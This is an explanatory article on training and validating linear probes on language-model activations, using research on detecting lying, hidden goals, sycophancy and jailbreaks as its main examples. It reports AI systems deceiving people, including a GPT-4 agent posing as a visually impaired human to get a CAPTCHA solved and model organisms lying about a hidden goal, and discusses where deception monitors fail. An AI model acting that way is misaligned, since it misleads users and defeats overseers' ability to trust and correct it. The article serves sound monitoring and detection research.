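# Linear probes on language-model activations: what they show about beliefs and preferences, and why few people can run them on deployed models

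## What a linear probe is and how it is trained

A linear probe is a small statistical model that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is misleading its user. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. Much of this work uses models whose parameters anyone can download, but some probes are in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to run probes on its deployed Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

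A probe might help show whether a model that gives a false answer internally represents that answer as false. The model may have learned the wrong fact, in which case there is no such representation to find, or it may have learned the right fact and given a different answer anyway. Both kinds of model can produce the same sentence, so a reader can't tell them apart from the sentence alone.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with two model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have some trait in order to study it. Both models denied having a particular hidden goal, but one of them did have it and was lying. Without the models' written reasoning, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe on the models' activations still separated them almost perfectly.

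A model's written text is sometimes enough to show that it is lying. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by posing as a human with poor eyesight. The agent had written in its private scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot, so anyone who could read the scratchpad could see the lie. But a model doesn't have to write its reasoning down, and Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that relying on written reasoning is fragile even when it exists.

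### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network, which processes each token on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

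*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream, the vectors that run between the layers, as a communication channel. Each token has its own vector. Each layer reads from that vector, computes something, and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it out. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It has 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model on which researchers have trained many probes.

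An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. A 1,000-token conversation in an 80-layer model produces 80,000 activations, each thousands of numbers long, and anyone who builds a probe has to decide which to use.

The individual entries of an activation have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and the model's weights to match, would not change what the model does. It therefore makes more sense to ask about directions, which are weighted combinations of all the entries, than about any single entry.

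### The probe, and why a linear one comes first

A linear probe is such a weighted combination. Write h for an activation and w for a list of weights of the same length. The probe computes

s(h) = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying each entry of h by the matching weight and adding up the products, and b is a constant. The result s is the probe score. Geometrically, w points in some direction through activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction the activation lies. For Llama-3.3-70B the probe has 8,193 fitted numbers, against some 70 billion in the model.

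The method comes from research on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and trained it to name the object in the picture. They kept the classifiers from influencing the network and compared them to thermometers. In ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the raw image to 31% at the deepest layer they measured, with almost no increases along the way.

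That result is possible because a layer can put information about the picture into a more usable format, even though it can only pass on or lose what the previous layer held. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the same file printed as rows of code. The code holds all the information, but only the photograph would help someone who has to run from the lion. A large and powerful classifier could find the lion in the code by itself, so its success would reveal little about the network under study. A weighted sum can do very little processing, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already done most of the processing needed.

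A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. In the same paper, probes on a small network for reading handwritten digits cut the error from 8% to 2% before any training, because random transformations of an image can already make it easier to classify. Researchers therefore say only that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations, which doesn't show that the model uses it. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this gap for a simple class of networks. Two groups of inputs can be separate at one layer, and a later layer can map both to the same output, so the separation has no effect on the result. Researchers address this problem with control tasks and with steering tests, which add a direction to the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

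Besides being simple, linear probes have a theoretical motivation. The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. It grew out of older work on word vectors, which found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". The hypothesis is also plausible because layers take in and give out information largely through linear operations, so later layers can easily use a feature that lies along a direction.

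In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by the end of 2025, and complained that the literature rarely defines it precisely. The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features linearly, has clear counterexamples. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), researchers found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and that two models use those circles to answer questions such as which day comes a given number of days after another. Others have found that models represent numbers as spirals, and that an older type of network represents a token's position as concentric shells. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false"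 for transformers, but grants that linear directions approximate many features well enough to be useful.

Even the best-known exception is disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges the idea that weekdays occupy a continuous circle. In one test, the researchers took tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six, keeping the preceding text the same. This let them separate real movement around a ring from shifts caused by that text.

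Linear probes can still work on some of these exceptions. If the seven days do sit on a circle, no single direction captures "day of the week", but a straight cut can still separate Monday from the other six, so a linear probe for Monday would work. The weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some features linearly, has plenty of support. But it can't be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a feature found not to be linear was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that any claim should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

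Their survey includes an example of why the feature must be chosen carefully. Researchers trained a model on records of the board game Othello and probed it for the state of the board. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. The information was in the model, but the first probes were trained to classify stones by color rather than by player. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information, though it is good evidence that this particular weighted sum, at this layer, does not recover it.

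### Choosing the property and collecting examples

Training a probe starts with choosing something to detect that can be labelled in a way someone can check. Deception is difficult to label because it involves intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead labelled statements that a model makes while believing them false. They built most of their data from conversations in which an earlier passage had already established the fact, so the transcript was enough to determine the label.

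The examples are positives, which have the property, and negatives, which lack it. The negatives need as much thought as the positives. For their cyberattack probe, Kramár and colleagues had security experts write and label attack requests, and added harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. A probe trained only on attacks and ordinary chat could separate the two by detecting security vocabulary, and would then also flag harmless questions from people studying security.

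A tidier solution is the contrast pair, two inputs as alike as possible except for the property of interest. Marks and Tegmark used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", where changing the country makes a true statement false. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) made pairs for sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They first asked the model science questions plainly to see what it would answer, then asked again with an invented biography of an expert user who favoured some option. The two inputs in each pair have the same biography and question, and differ only in the user's preferred answer and the model's reply. In one of them, the model has switched its answer to agree with the user.

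The labels also have to account for what the model can do, so that a probe for dishonesty does not learn to detect ignorance. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) kept only cases in which the model answered correctly under neutral questioning. They also studied training with few positive examples, as would be necessary if a model rarely misbehaved. With one to ten positives, training on every available negative gave better probes than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 to 150 positives, this advantage mostly disappeared. Adding positives written by another language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but using them to expand the set of positives tenfold or more made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the style of the generated text.

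### Running the model and choosing where to read

Next, the researchers run the model on every example and save its activations. The model is frozen, meaning its own weights do not change. Saving activations requires access to the model's internals, which a chat window does not give. For someone with that access, running a probe takes little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds only a weighted sum.

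The next step is to choose a layer, and in most experiments the middle layers work best. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six properties, including refusal and truthfulness, in which probes on a 28-layer model worked best at layer 15. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on an open model, Gemma-3-27B, to predict how strongly it favours a given task. They measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was about 0.6 at layer 2, rose to a plateau of around 0.83 between layers 26 and 35, and then declined slowly towards layer 59. Nobody has a settled explanation for this pattern. The mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the final layer, but experimenters find it most clearly in the intermediate layers.

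Training a probe also requires choosing which token to read activations from. Attention carries information forwards, so late tokens can hold a summary of what came before. To find where a model stores the truth of a statement, Marks and Tegmark copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, one position at a time, and checked whether the model's true-or-false answer changed. They found the expected effects at the decisive word and at the point where the model gives its answer, but also an effect at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. They read their activations at the full stop. Gilg and colleagues similarly read Gemma's activations at the marker that closes the user's message. Two neighbouring positions did equally well, to within 0.01, while an average over all the words of the task did noticeably worse. For truth probes, Ying and colleagues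 found that averaging worked better, and used the average over the model's answer. There is no general rule, so it makes sense to try several positions.

When researchers try many probes and report only the best score, that score partly reflects luck. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) fitted a probe at each of 80 layers for each of six training sets, 480 in all, then picked the best probe for each training set and put those six through further tests. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which studies attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, gives its main results for the layer that scored best on the evaluation data. The paper is open about this and presents the figure as the strongest signal that any layer contains. For practical use, it recommends choosing the layer on a small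 separate set of labelled examples and then keeping that choice fixed.

The usual safeguard is to split the data in advance. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 tasks to fit their probe, 1,000 to tune it and 1,000 to test it. When data are scarce, researchers can use cross-validation, as Ying and colleagues did. They divided the data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

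### Fitting the weights

The simplest way to find w is the difference of means. Average the activations of the positives, average those of the negatives, and subtract:

w = (mean of positives) − (mean of negatives)

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The positives are (3,1) and (5,3), and the negatives are (1,1) and (1,3). Their means are (4,2) and (1,2), and subtracting the second mean from the first gives w = (3,0). The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups. With b set to zero, the positives score 9 and 15, and the negatives both score 3. The average scores are 12 and 3, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 7.5. A new activation of (3,5) scores 3×3 + 0×5 = 9, which is above 7.5, so the probe flags it.

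This method has no settings to tune and gives a usable answer from few examples, but it ignores how the entries vary together. In the two positives above, for example, the second number rises with the first. Marks and Tegmark describe a version that corrects for this by multiplying the difference of means by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix (a table of how the entries vary together within each group). Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. On the same four examples, it gives the weights (12,−6) and a midpoint threshold of 18. The new activation (3,5) now scores 36 − 30 = 6, which is below the threshold, so the probe doesn't flag it.

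Two standard methods trained on the same data therefore give different answers for (3,5), though both separate the four training examples perfectly. The answers differ because (3,5) lies outside the training data, and the corrected version discounts the first number when the second is unusually high. Marks and Tegmark recommend the correction only when new data resemble the training data. Real probes have thousands of entries, which leaves far more room for such disagreements.

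Logistic regression is the usual choice for yes-or-no properties when there are enough labelled examples. It turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

and looks for the w and b that make the correct labels as probable as possible. With y = 1 for a positive and y = 0 for a negative, the quantity to minimise over N examples is

−(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + α‖w‖²

The first part penalizes confident mistakes. The second penalizes large weights, with a strength α that researchers tune on held-out data. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this form, reading the activation at the last token of each sentence. The penalty on large weights matters because activations have so many entries. With 8,192 entries and a few hundred examples, some set of weights will almost always classify the training data perfectly, even if the labels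 are random. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from such a probe would be meaningless. Fitting is otherwise easy because the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the training examples, but this may differ from the direction along which the property varies. If truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as topic, lies along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression will tilt away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and that its directions had more influence on the model's output. The tilt may do no harm when a probe is used only for detection. When Ying and colleagues compared how well truth probes trained with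 the three methods carried over between subject areas, logistic regression did best.

A difference of means and the weights of a fitted probe are both lists of 8,192 numbers, and people call both "the direction", but they are different kinds of object. The difference of means is a displacement from the mean of one group of activations to the mean of another, while the weights are a rule for measuring activations. If we multiply the second entry of every activation by ten, the displacement becomes ten times larger in that entry, but the measuring rule must become ten times smaller there to give the same scores as before. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this distinction in abstract terms. The Σ⁻¹ correction converts a displacement into a measuring rule. A displacement is the natural thing to add to a model's activations, and a measuring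 rule is the natural thing to read them with. A study that fits one and uses it as the other should justify doing so.

Some properties come in degrees, and for these the standard tool is ridge regression. It picks w and b to minimise

Σ (y − w·h − b)² + α‖w‖²

where y is now a number and no longer a label. Gilg and colleagues needed this for preferences. They gave the model two tasks at a time and let it choose which to carry out, then assigned every task a value such that the values best explained the choices. Those values became the y in the formula. The penalty does the same work as in logistic regression. A graded probe needs no threshold unless someone wants to act on its output.

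### From scores to decisions

A probe gives one score per activation, and a conversation contains many activations, so they or their scores have to be combined. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested four ways of reducing a text to one list of numbers before scoring it: the average over all tokens, the maximum, the last token alone, and a weighted average. One can also score every token first and then combine the scores. If four tokens score 1, 1, 10 and 0, their average is 3 and their maximum is 10. The average is steady but dilutes a brief signal. The maximum preserves that signal but is more likely to give a false positive as the text grows. Very long inputs need their own probe designs.

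The developer then chooses a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. The midpoint in the worked example treats false alarms and misses as equally bad, which is seldom desirable. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. These weights reflect a judgement that attacks are rare, ordinary users are many, and wrongly flagging the occasional security question is tolerable. A developer with different priorities would set a different threshold on the same probe.

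Because the threshold depends on such judgements, researchers usually compare probes by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so guessing gives 0.5. In the worked example, the positives score 9 and 15 and the negatives both score 3. The positive scores higher in all four pairs, so the AUROC is 1. If one of the negatives scored 10 instead, the positive would score higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC would be 0.75.

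An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe ranks false statements above true ones more often than not. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on statements made under an instruction to play a dishonest person, where a true statement breaks the instruction. On ordinary true and false statements, that probe had an AUROC of about 0.28. Reversing its sign would give about 0.72, but researchers would need labelled examples from the new setting to know that they should reverse it.

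AUROC is seriously limited as a measure of how well a probe would work as an alarm, because it averages over all thresholds, most of which nobody would choose, and ignores how rare the positives are. In the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the probe that told the lying denial from the honest one, a larger design than a linear probe, had an AUROC of 99.5%. At the threshold they had set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies. Its false positive rate, the share of negatives (here, honest denials) that it wrongly flagged, was 3%.

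Whether a false positive rate is small enough depends on the number of negatives. Suppose a probe catches 95% of true cases at a false positive rate of 1%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.94. If one conversation in 10,000 is a true case, a million conversations contain 100 true cases, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, or 9,999. Fewer than 1% of its 10,094 alarms are therefore correct.

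In general, if a share q of conversations are true cases, and the probe catches a share r of them at a false positive rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

The high share of false alarms comes mostly from the low base rate q. The same probe, tested on a million examples of which half are positive, as laboratory test sets often are, would produce 475,000 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be right.

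If one case in 10,000 is a true one, the hypothetical probe would need a false positive rate of about 0.0095%, or roughly one in 10,500 innocent conversations, for half of its alarms to be right. Measuring a rate that low takes a very large test set, since 10,000 negatives would yield only about one false alarm on average. It is therefore good practice to report, alongside AUROC, how many positives a probe catches at a fixed low false positive rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim use a rate of 1%, which is still lenient for rare events.

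A probe with many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues used their probe to classify the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a full language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

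## How to tell a real internal signal from a correlated one

A high AUROC shows that a probe can separate two groups of examples, but not which difference between the groups the probe detects. Suppose a probe scores a model's lies above its honest answers. If the lies are also longer, or all follow an instruction to lie, a probe that detects length or the instruction will separate the groups just as well.

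Researchers can make three claims about a probe, each harder to support than the last. The weakest is that the property can be decoded from the activations, which requires the probe to do better on new examples than chance or memorisation would allow. A stronger claim is that the probe tracks the property itself and not something that usually accompanies it. To support this, researchers need to test the probe on examples that break the usual pattern, such as long honest answers and short lies if lies are usually longer, and compare it with simpler ways of predicting the same labels. The strongest claim is that the model uses the signal. A high probe score can't establish this, so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

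Researchers who studied grammar in language models encountered this problem early. They trained probes to predict properties such as parts of speech, and sometimes treated high accuracy as evidence of how the model worked. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviewed these studies and found the inference weak. An accuracy of 87.8%, Belinkov's example, means little without a baseline, and it doesn't show that the model uses the property. In one experiment from the review, researchers trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

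### Chance and memorisation

The simplest check is to shuffle the labels among the examples and train the probe again. The new score shows how well the same procedure does when the labels have no relation to the activations. Researchers who picked the best of 80 layers for the real probe should do the same for the shuffled one, so that both scores have the same chance to benefit from luck. Shuffling rules out luck and overfitting but not a correlate such as text length, because it breaks the labels' link to the correlate as well as to the signal.

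Another check is to keep the labels but replace the probe's direction with random ones. If many random directions separate the labeled groups nearly as well as the fitted one, the groups differ in some broad way, and there is less reason to treat the fitted direction as special.

Neither check deals with memorisation. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could score well by identifying each word and looking it up in a memorised list. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this a probe can do. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can only learn them by memorising. Unlike shuffled labels, though, they stay attached to their words, so a memorised list still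 works on new sentences. The measure that follows from this is

selectivity = task accuracy − control accuracy

On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may have given better accuracy only because it made words easier to identify.

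There are good objections to using control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task must treat "love" as always a noun or always a verb, which no real language task does, and that the best possible solution is pure memorisation. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences. This matters for truth and deception because sentences seldom recur the way words do.

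The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will help recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting each activation's position. One control therefore gives all activations from the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes predicted the real labels better than these shuffled ones, with average AUROC gains of 0.28 and 0.26 on the two models.

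High selectivity is evidence against memorisation, but correlates need separate checks. If topic and truth go together in the data, a probe that picks up a statement's topic would also have high selectivity as a truth probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, is therefore too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations "genuinely" encode the property.

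### The wording and the model's own answer

Many correlates are visible in the text, so an obvious check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes four such classifiers for a probe that detects unsafe requests. One uses single words, one uses single words and adjacent pairs, one uses sequences of three to five characters, and one uses only the length of the request. The first three use the same kind of logistic regression as the probe, but with counts instead of activations. The length classifier needs no fitting.

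Such classifiers can be hard to beat. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier based on words and word pairs reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Most such texts contain slurs or stock phrases that identify them. A probe that scores 0.95 on these texts may work well as a filter, but the score is poor evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

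A harder test uses examples whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the kind of capability a request calls for, and tested the probes on 220 requests written with misleading surface cues. The probes were right 79% of the time about the feature each request was designed to disguise, while two classifiers that saw only the text were right about 62% of the time. One classifier counted short word sequences, and the other used E5, a separate model that turns a text into a single vector.

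A separate encoder like E5 is a stronger baseline than word counts because it captures some of the text's meaning. If a probe on the encoder's vectors does as well as a probe on the model's activations, the labels can be predicted from the text without the model, so the result is not evidence of a state particular to the model. Gilg and colleagues make this comparison for their preference probes. If the probe on the model's activations does better, the reason may still be that the model captures the text's meaning better than the encoder, which is usually much smaller.

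The easiest alternative to probing a model is to prompt it with the question directly. If its answers predict the labels as well as the probe does, the probe adds little in practice. The comparison also matters for interpretation when researchers read the activations just before the model replies, because the probe may then be detecting the reply the model is about to write.

### Predicting activations from features

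All these checks still run from activations to a property. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their "encoding probe" takes a set of known features of the input, such as the words, their grammatical roles and the identity of the speaker, and uses ridge regression to predict the activations. They measure the share of variation in the activations that the features fail to predict:

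unexplained variance = (squared prediction errors, summed) / (squared deviations from the mean, summed)

They then remove one group of features, fit the regression again, and see how much this share rises. The rise is what that group contributes beyond all the others. If grammar were decodable only because certain words tend to play certain roles, removing the grammatical features would not raise the share as long as the word features remained.

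In BERT, an older text model, and in two speech models, removing grammar did worsen the results, so word identity could not fully explain why grammar was decodable. Other properties were easy to decode but contributed little to the activations. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet the features describing speech sounds contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did. In a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, ordinary probes could still extract speech sounds from the top layers, although speech sounds accounted for almost none of the variation in those layers' activations.

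The encoding probe handles correlated features better than an ordinary probe, but only the features that researchers think to include. Feature groups with more numbers in them can also look more important just because they are larger. Shen and colleagues stress that the method is observational. A signal could account for a tiny share of the variation and still determine the model's behavior, so a small contribution is not evidence that the feature is unused.

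### A probe for recognising deception

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues ran several of these checks on a single probe in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study mainly of how much confidence models report in deceptive answers. In a supplementary experiment, they showed Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B their own finished answers, asked whether each was deceptive, and read the activations at the last token before the verdict. Another language model supplied the labels after reading both the original reasoning and the answer.

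In some of the data, the prompt told the model to answer falsely. A probe could have detected deception by finding traces of that instruction in the written reasoning, so the researchers also ran a version in which the model saw only the final answer and its explanation. The table gives the AUROCs for that version. The rows for random directions and shuffled labels show the 95th percentile, the score that one attempt in twenty exceeds.

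| | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Probe, difference of means | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Model's stated verdict | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Random directions | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The test with shuffled labels rules out luck. Hiding the reasoning made little difference, so the probe was not relying on the instruction in the reasoning. But 0.5 is the wrong baseline, because random directions reached 0.87 on GPT-OSS with the reasoning included. Deceptive and honest answers evidently produce activations that differ in some broad way. The fitted probe improves on a high-scoring random direction by 0.19 for Qwen and 0.12 for GPT-OSS.

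The probe's lead over the stated verdict is smaller still, at 0.07 and 0.04 for logistic regression. The margins of error don't overlap, so the lead is probably real, but it need not mean that the model detects more deception than it reports. The researchers trained the probe on the other model's labels, so it may have learned that model's standard of deception, while the stated verdict had no such training. The controls also don't include a text-only classifier, which would have shown how much the wording of an answer reveals about whether it is deceptive.

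On a third set of scenarios, held out from training, the probe scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Asad and colleagues advise against relying on this result. Nearly every deceptive answer in those scenarios came from a prompt that asked for a falsehood, so the probe may have been detecting the effects of such prompts rather than deception.

They then tested whether the same direction was active while the model was writing a deceptive answer, which is closer to what a monitor would need. They averaged the activations over each response and compared pairs of responses to the same item, one labelled deceptive and one not. The answer-only probes ranked the deceptive response higher in 66% to 69% of pairs, below the 95th percentile for random directions, which was 73% on Qwen and 82% on GPT-OSS. On GPT-OSS, the scores shifted just as much between two responses with the same label when only one of the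 prompts had asked for a falsehood, so the prompt alone could account for the effect.

Random directions did so well because a few components dominate the averaged activations. The largest tracks the length of the response, and almost any direction picks up some of that component. According to Asad and colleagues, a decisive test would whiten the activations (rescale them so that no component varies more than another) before drawing the random directions, so that length would no longer dominate. This requires saving the raw activations from generation. Until someone runs this test, the experiment leaves open whether the models represent their deception as they write.

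### Whether the model uses the signal

The most direct way to test for use is steering, in which researchers change an activation h to

h′ = h + αd

for a direction d and a strength α. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, sets a demanding standard for success. Raising the represented height of a mug should make the robot move as it would if the mug really were higher.

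Steering can fail even when a probe can read the information from the model's activations. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a probe that was more than 93% accurate at every layer of the small model Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Steering from London to Paris at a late layer made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the same intervention at the middle layer did nothing. Steering worked at layers where applying the model's output step directly to the activation could already produce the right word. A null result from steering may therefore mean only that the researcher picked the wrong layer.

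The strength of the steering matters too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely in some conversations, and found a direction that recovered the truth perfectly. Adding that direction at four different strengths produced no truthful answers in 1,000 conversations at each strength. However, the additions were small, at most 8.6% of the typical size of an activation at that layer. Large additions can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the property, so Billa also measured how far steering changed the output on 50 unrelated prompts.

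A successful steering result can also mislead. Billa explains the effect of steering by the added direction's direct contribution to the scores for the next word. A direction that raises the score of "Paris" will make the model write "Paris" whether or not the model uses that direction to work out where something is. A good probe also doesn't show which direction to add. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probe weights sorted a medical model's failures into three types almost as well as directions computed by contrasting groups of examples (51.2% and 51.5%), but the two methods gave clearly different directions.

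Erasure works the other way round. If u is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, researchers remove it with

h′ = h − (h·u)u

and check whether the model gets worse at its task. They commonly read a large drop as evidence that the model needed the information, and no drop as evidence that it didn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because removing one direction usually doesn't remove the information. Suppose a model writes a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe stops working, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. If later layers use the first copy, the model fails at a task whose answer is still in its activations. If they use the second, the model carries on as before, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it never needed y.

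Jiang found both patterns in small models trained on simple tasks. On bracket counting, erasing the probe's direction reduced accuracy by nearly a third, yet a newly trained probe did as well as the original. On deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, erasing one direction from a pretrained model reduced its accuracy by 0.02%. Jiang then used a slower method, repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction until no linear probe beat chance. With all those directions removed, the same model lost almost all its accuracy. Across two pretrained models, the relative losses were 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for removing the same number of random directions.

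Repeated erasure is a much better test, but it can remove too much. If truth and topic are correlated in the data, removing every direction that predicts truth will also remove some information about topic, and a comparison with random directions won't reveal this. Erasure can also leave behind information encoded nonlinearly.

A probe's direction may combine parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model followed instructions to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of simpler features, and ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing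 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the answers between "True" and "False", and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

Some of that gap arises because the shared features were chosen for their effect on the answer. When the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the figures were 12% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. The order stayed the same, but the probe-only features no longer seemed to have so little effect. The features influenced the answer without restoring the correct one, so the flips didn't make the model honest. In one test, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way.

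The remaining method is to swap activations between two runs, as Marks and Tegmark did with true and false statements. If the output changes, something in the copied activation affected it. But that activation also contains everything else that differs between the runs, so the inputs should be nearly identical.

For a more specific test, researchers can swap only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, but Jiang cites work showing that this can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, but later layers would respond if it changed. The true run then has (1, 0) and the false run has (0, 0). Swapping the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the true run into the false run changes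 the false run's activation to (0.5, 0.5). The second number is no longer 0, so the output changes, and the model appears to use the truth signal even though later layers ignore it. Swapping the whole activation gives (1, 0), which correctly leaves the output unchanged.

### How many deception directions there are

Researchers often write about "the" truth direction or "the" deception direction. Repeatedly removing directions, as Jiang did to test whether a model needs them, can also test whether there is only one such direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) applied this method to six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, four from the Qwen 2.5 family and two that DeepSeek had further trained to reason before answering. Each model wrote arguments for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, and the researchers trained logistic regression probes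 on the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

The probes did no better than chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter models. They were right 70% to 80% of the time on models with 7 billion parameters or more, and more than 90% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The larger models were also better at the task, with an evaluator classing 79.2% of the largest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, against 66.5% of the smallest's. The researchers filtered out unsuitable arguments, but some of the improvement may still come from clearer examples rather than clearer internal signals. They also acknowledge that asking a model to argue for a wrong answer may not produce real deception. A probe trained on such data could be detecting the request to argue for a wrong answer instead of deception.

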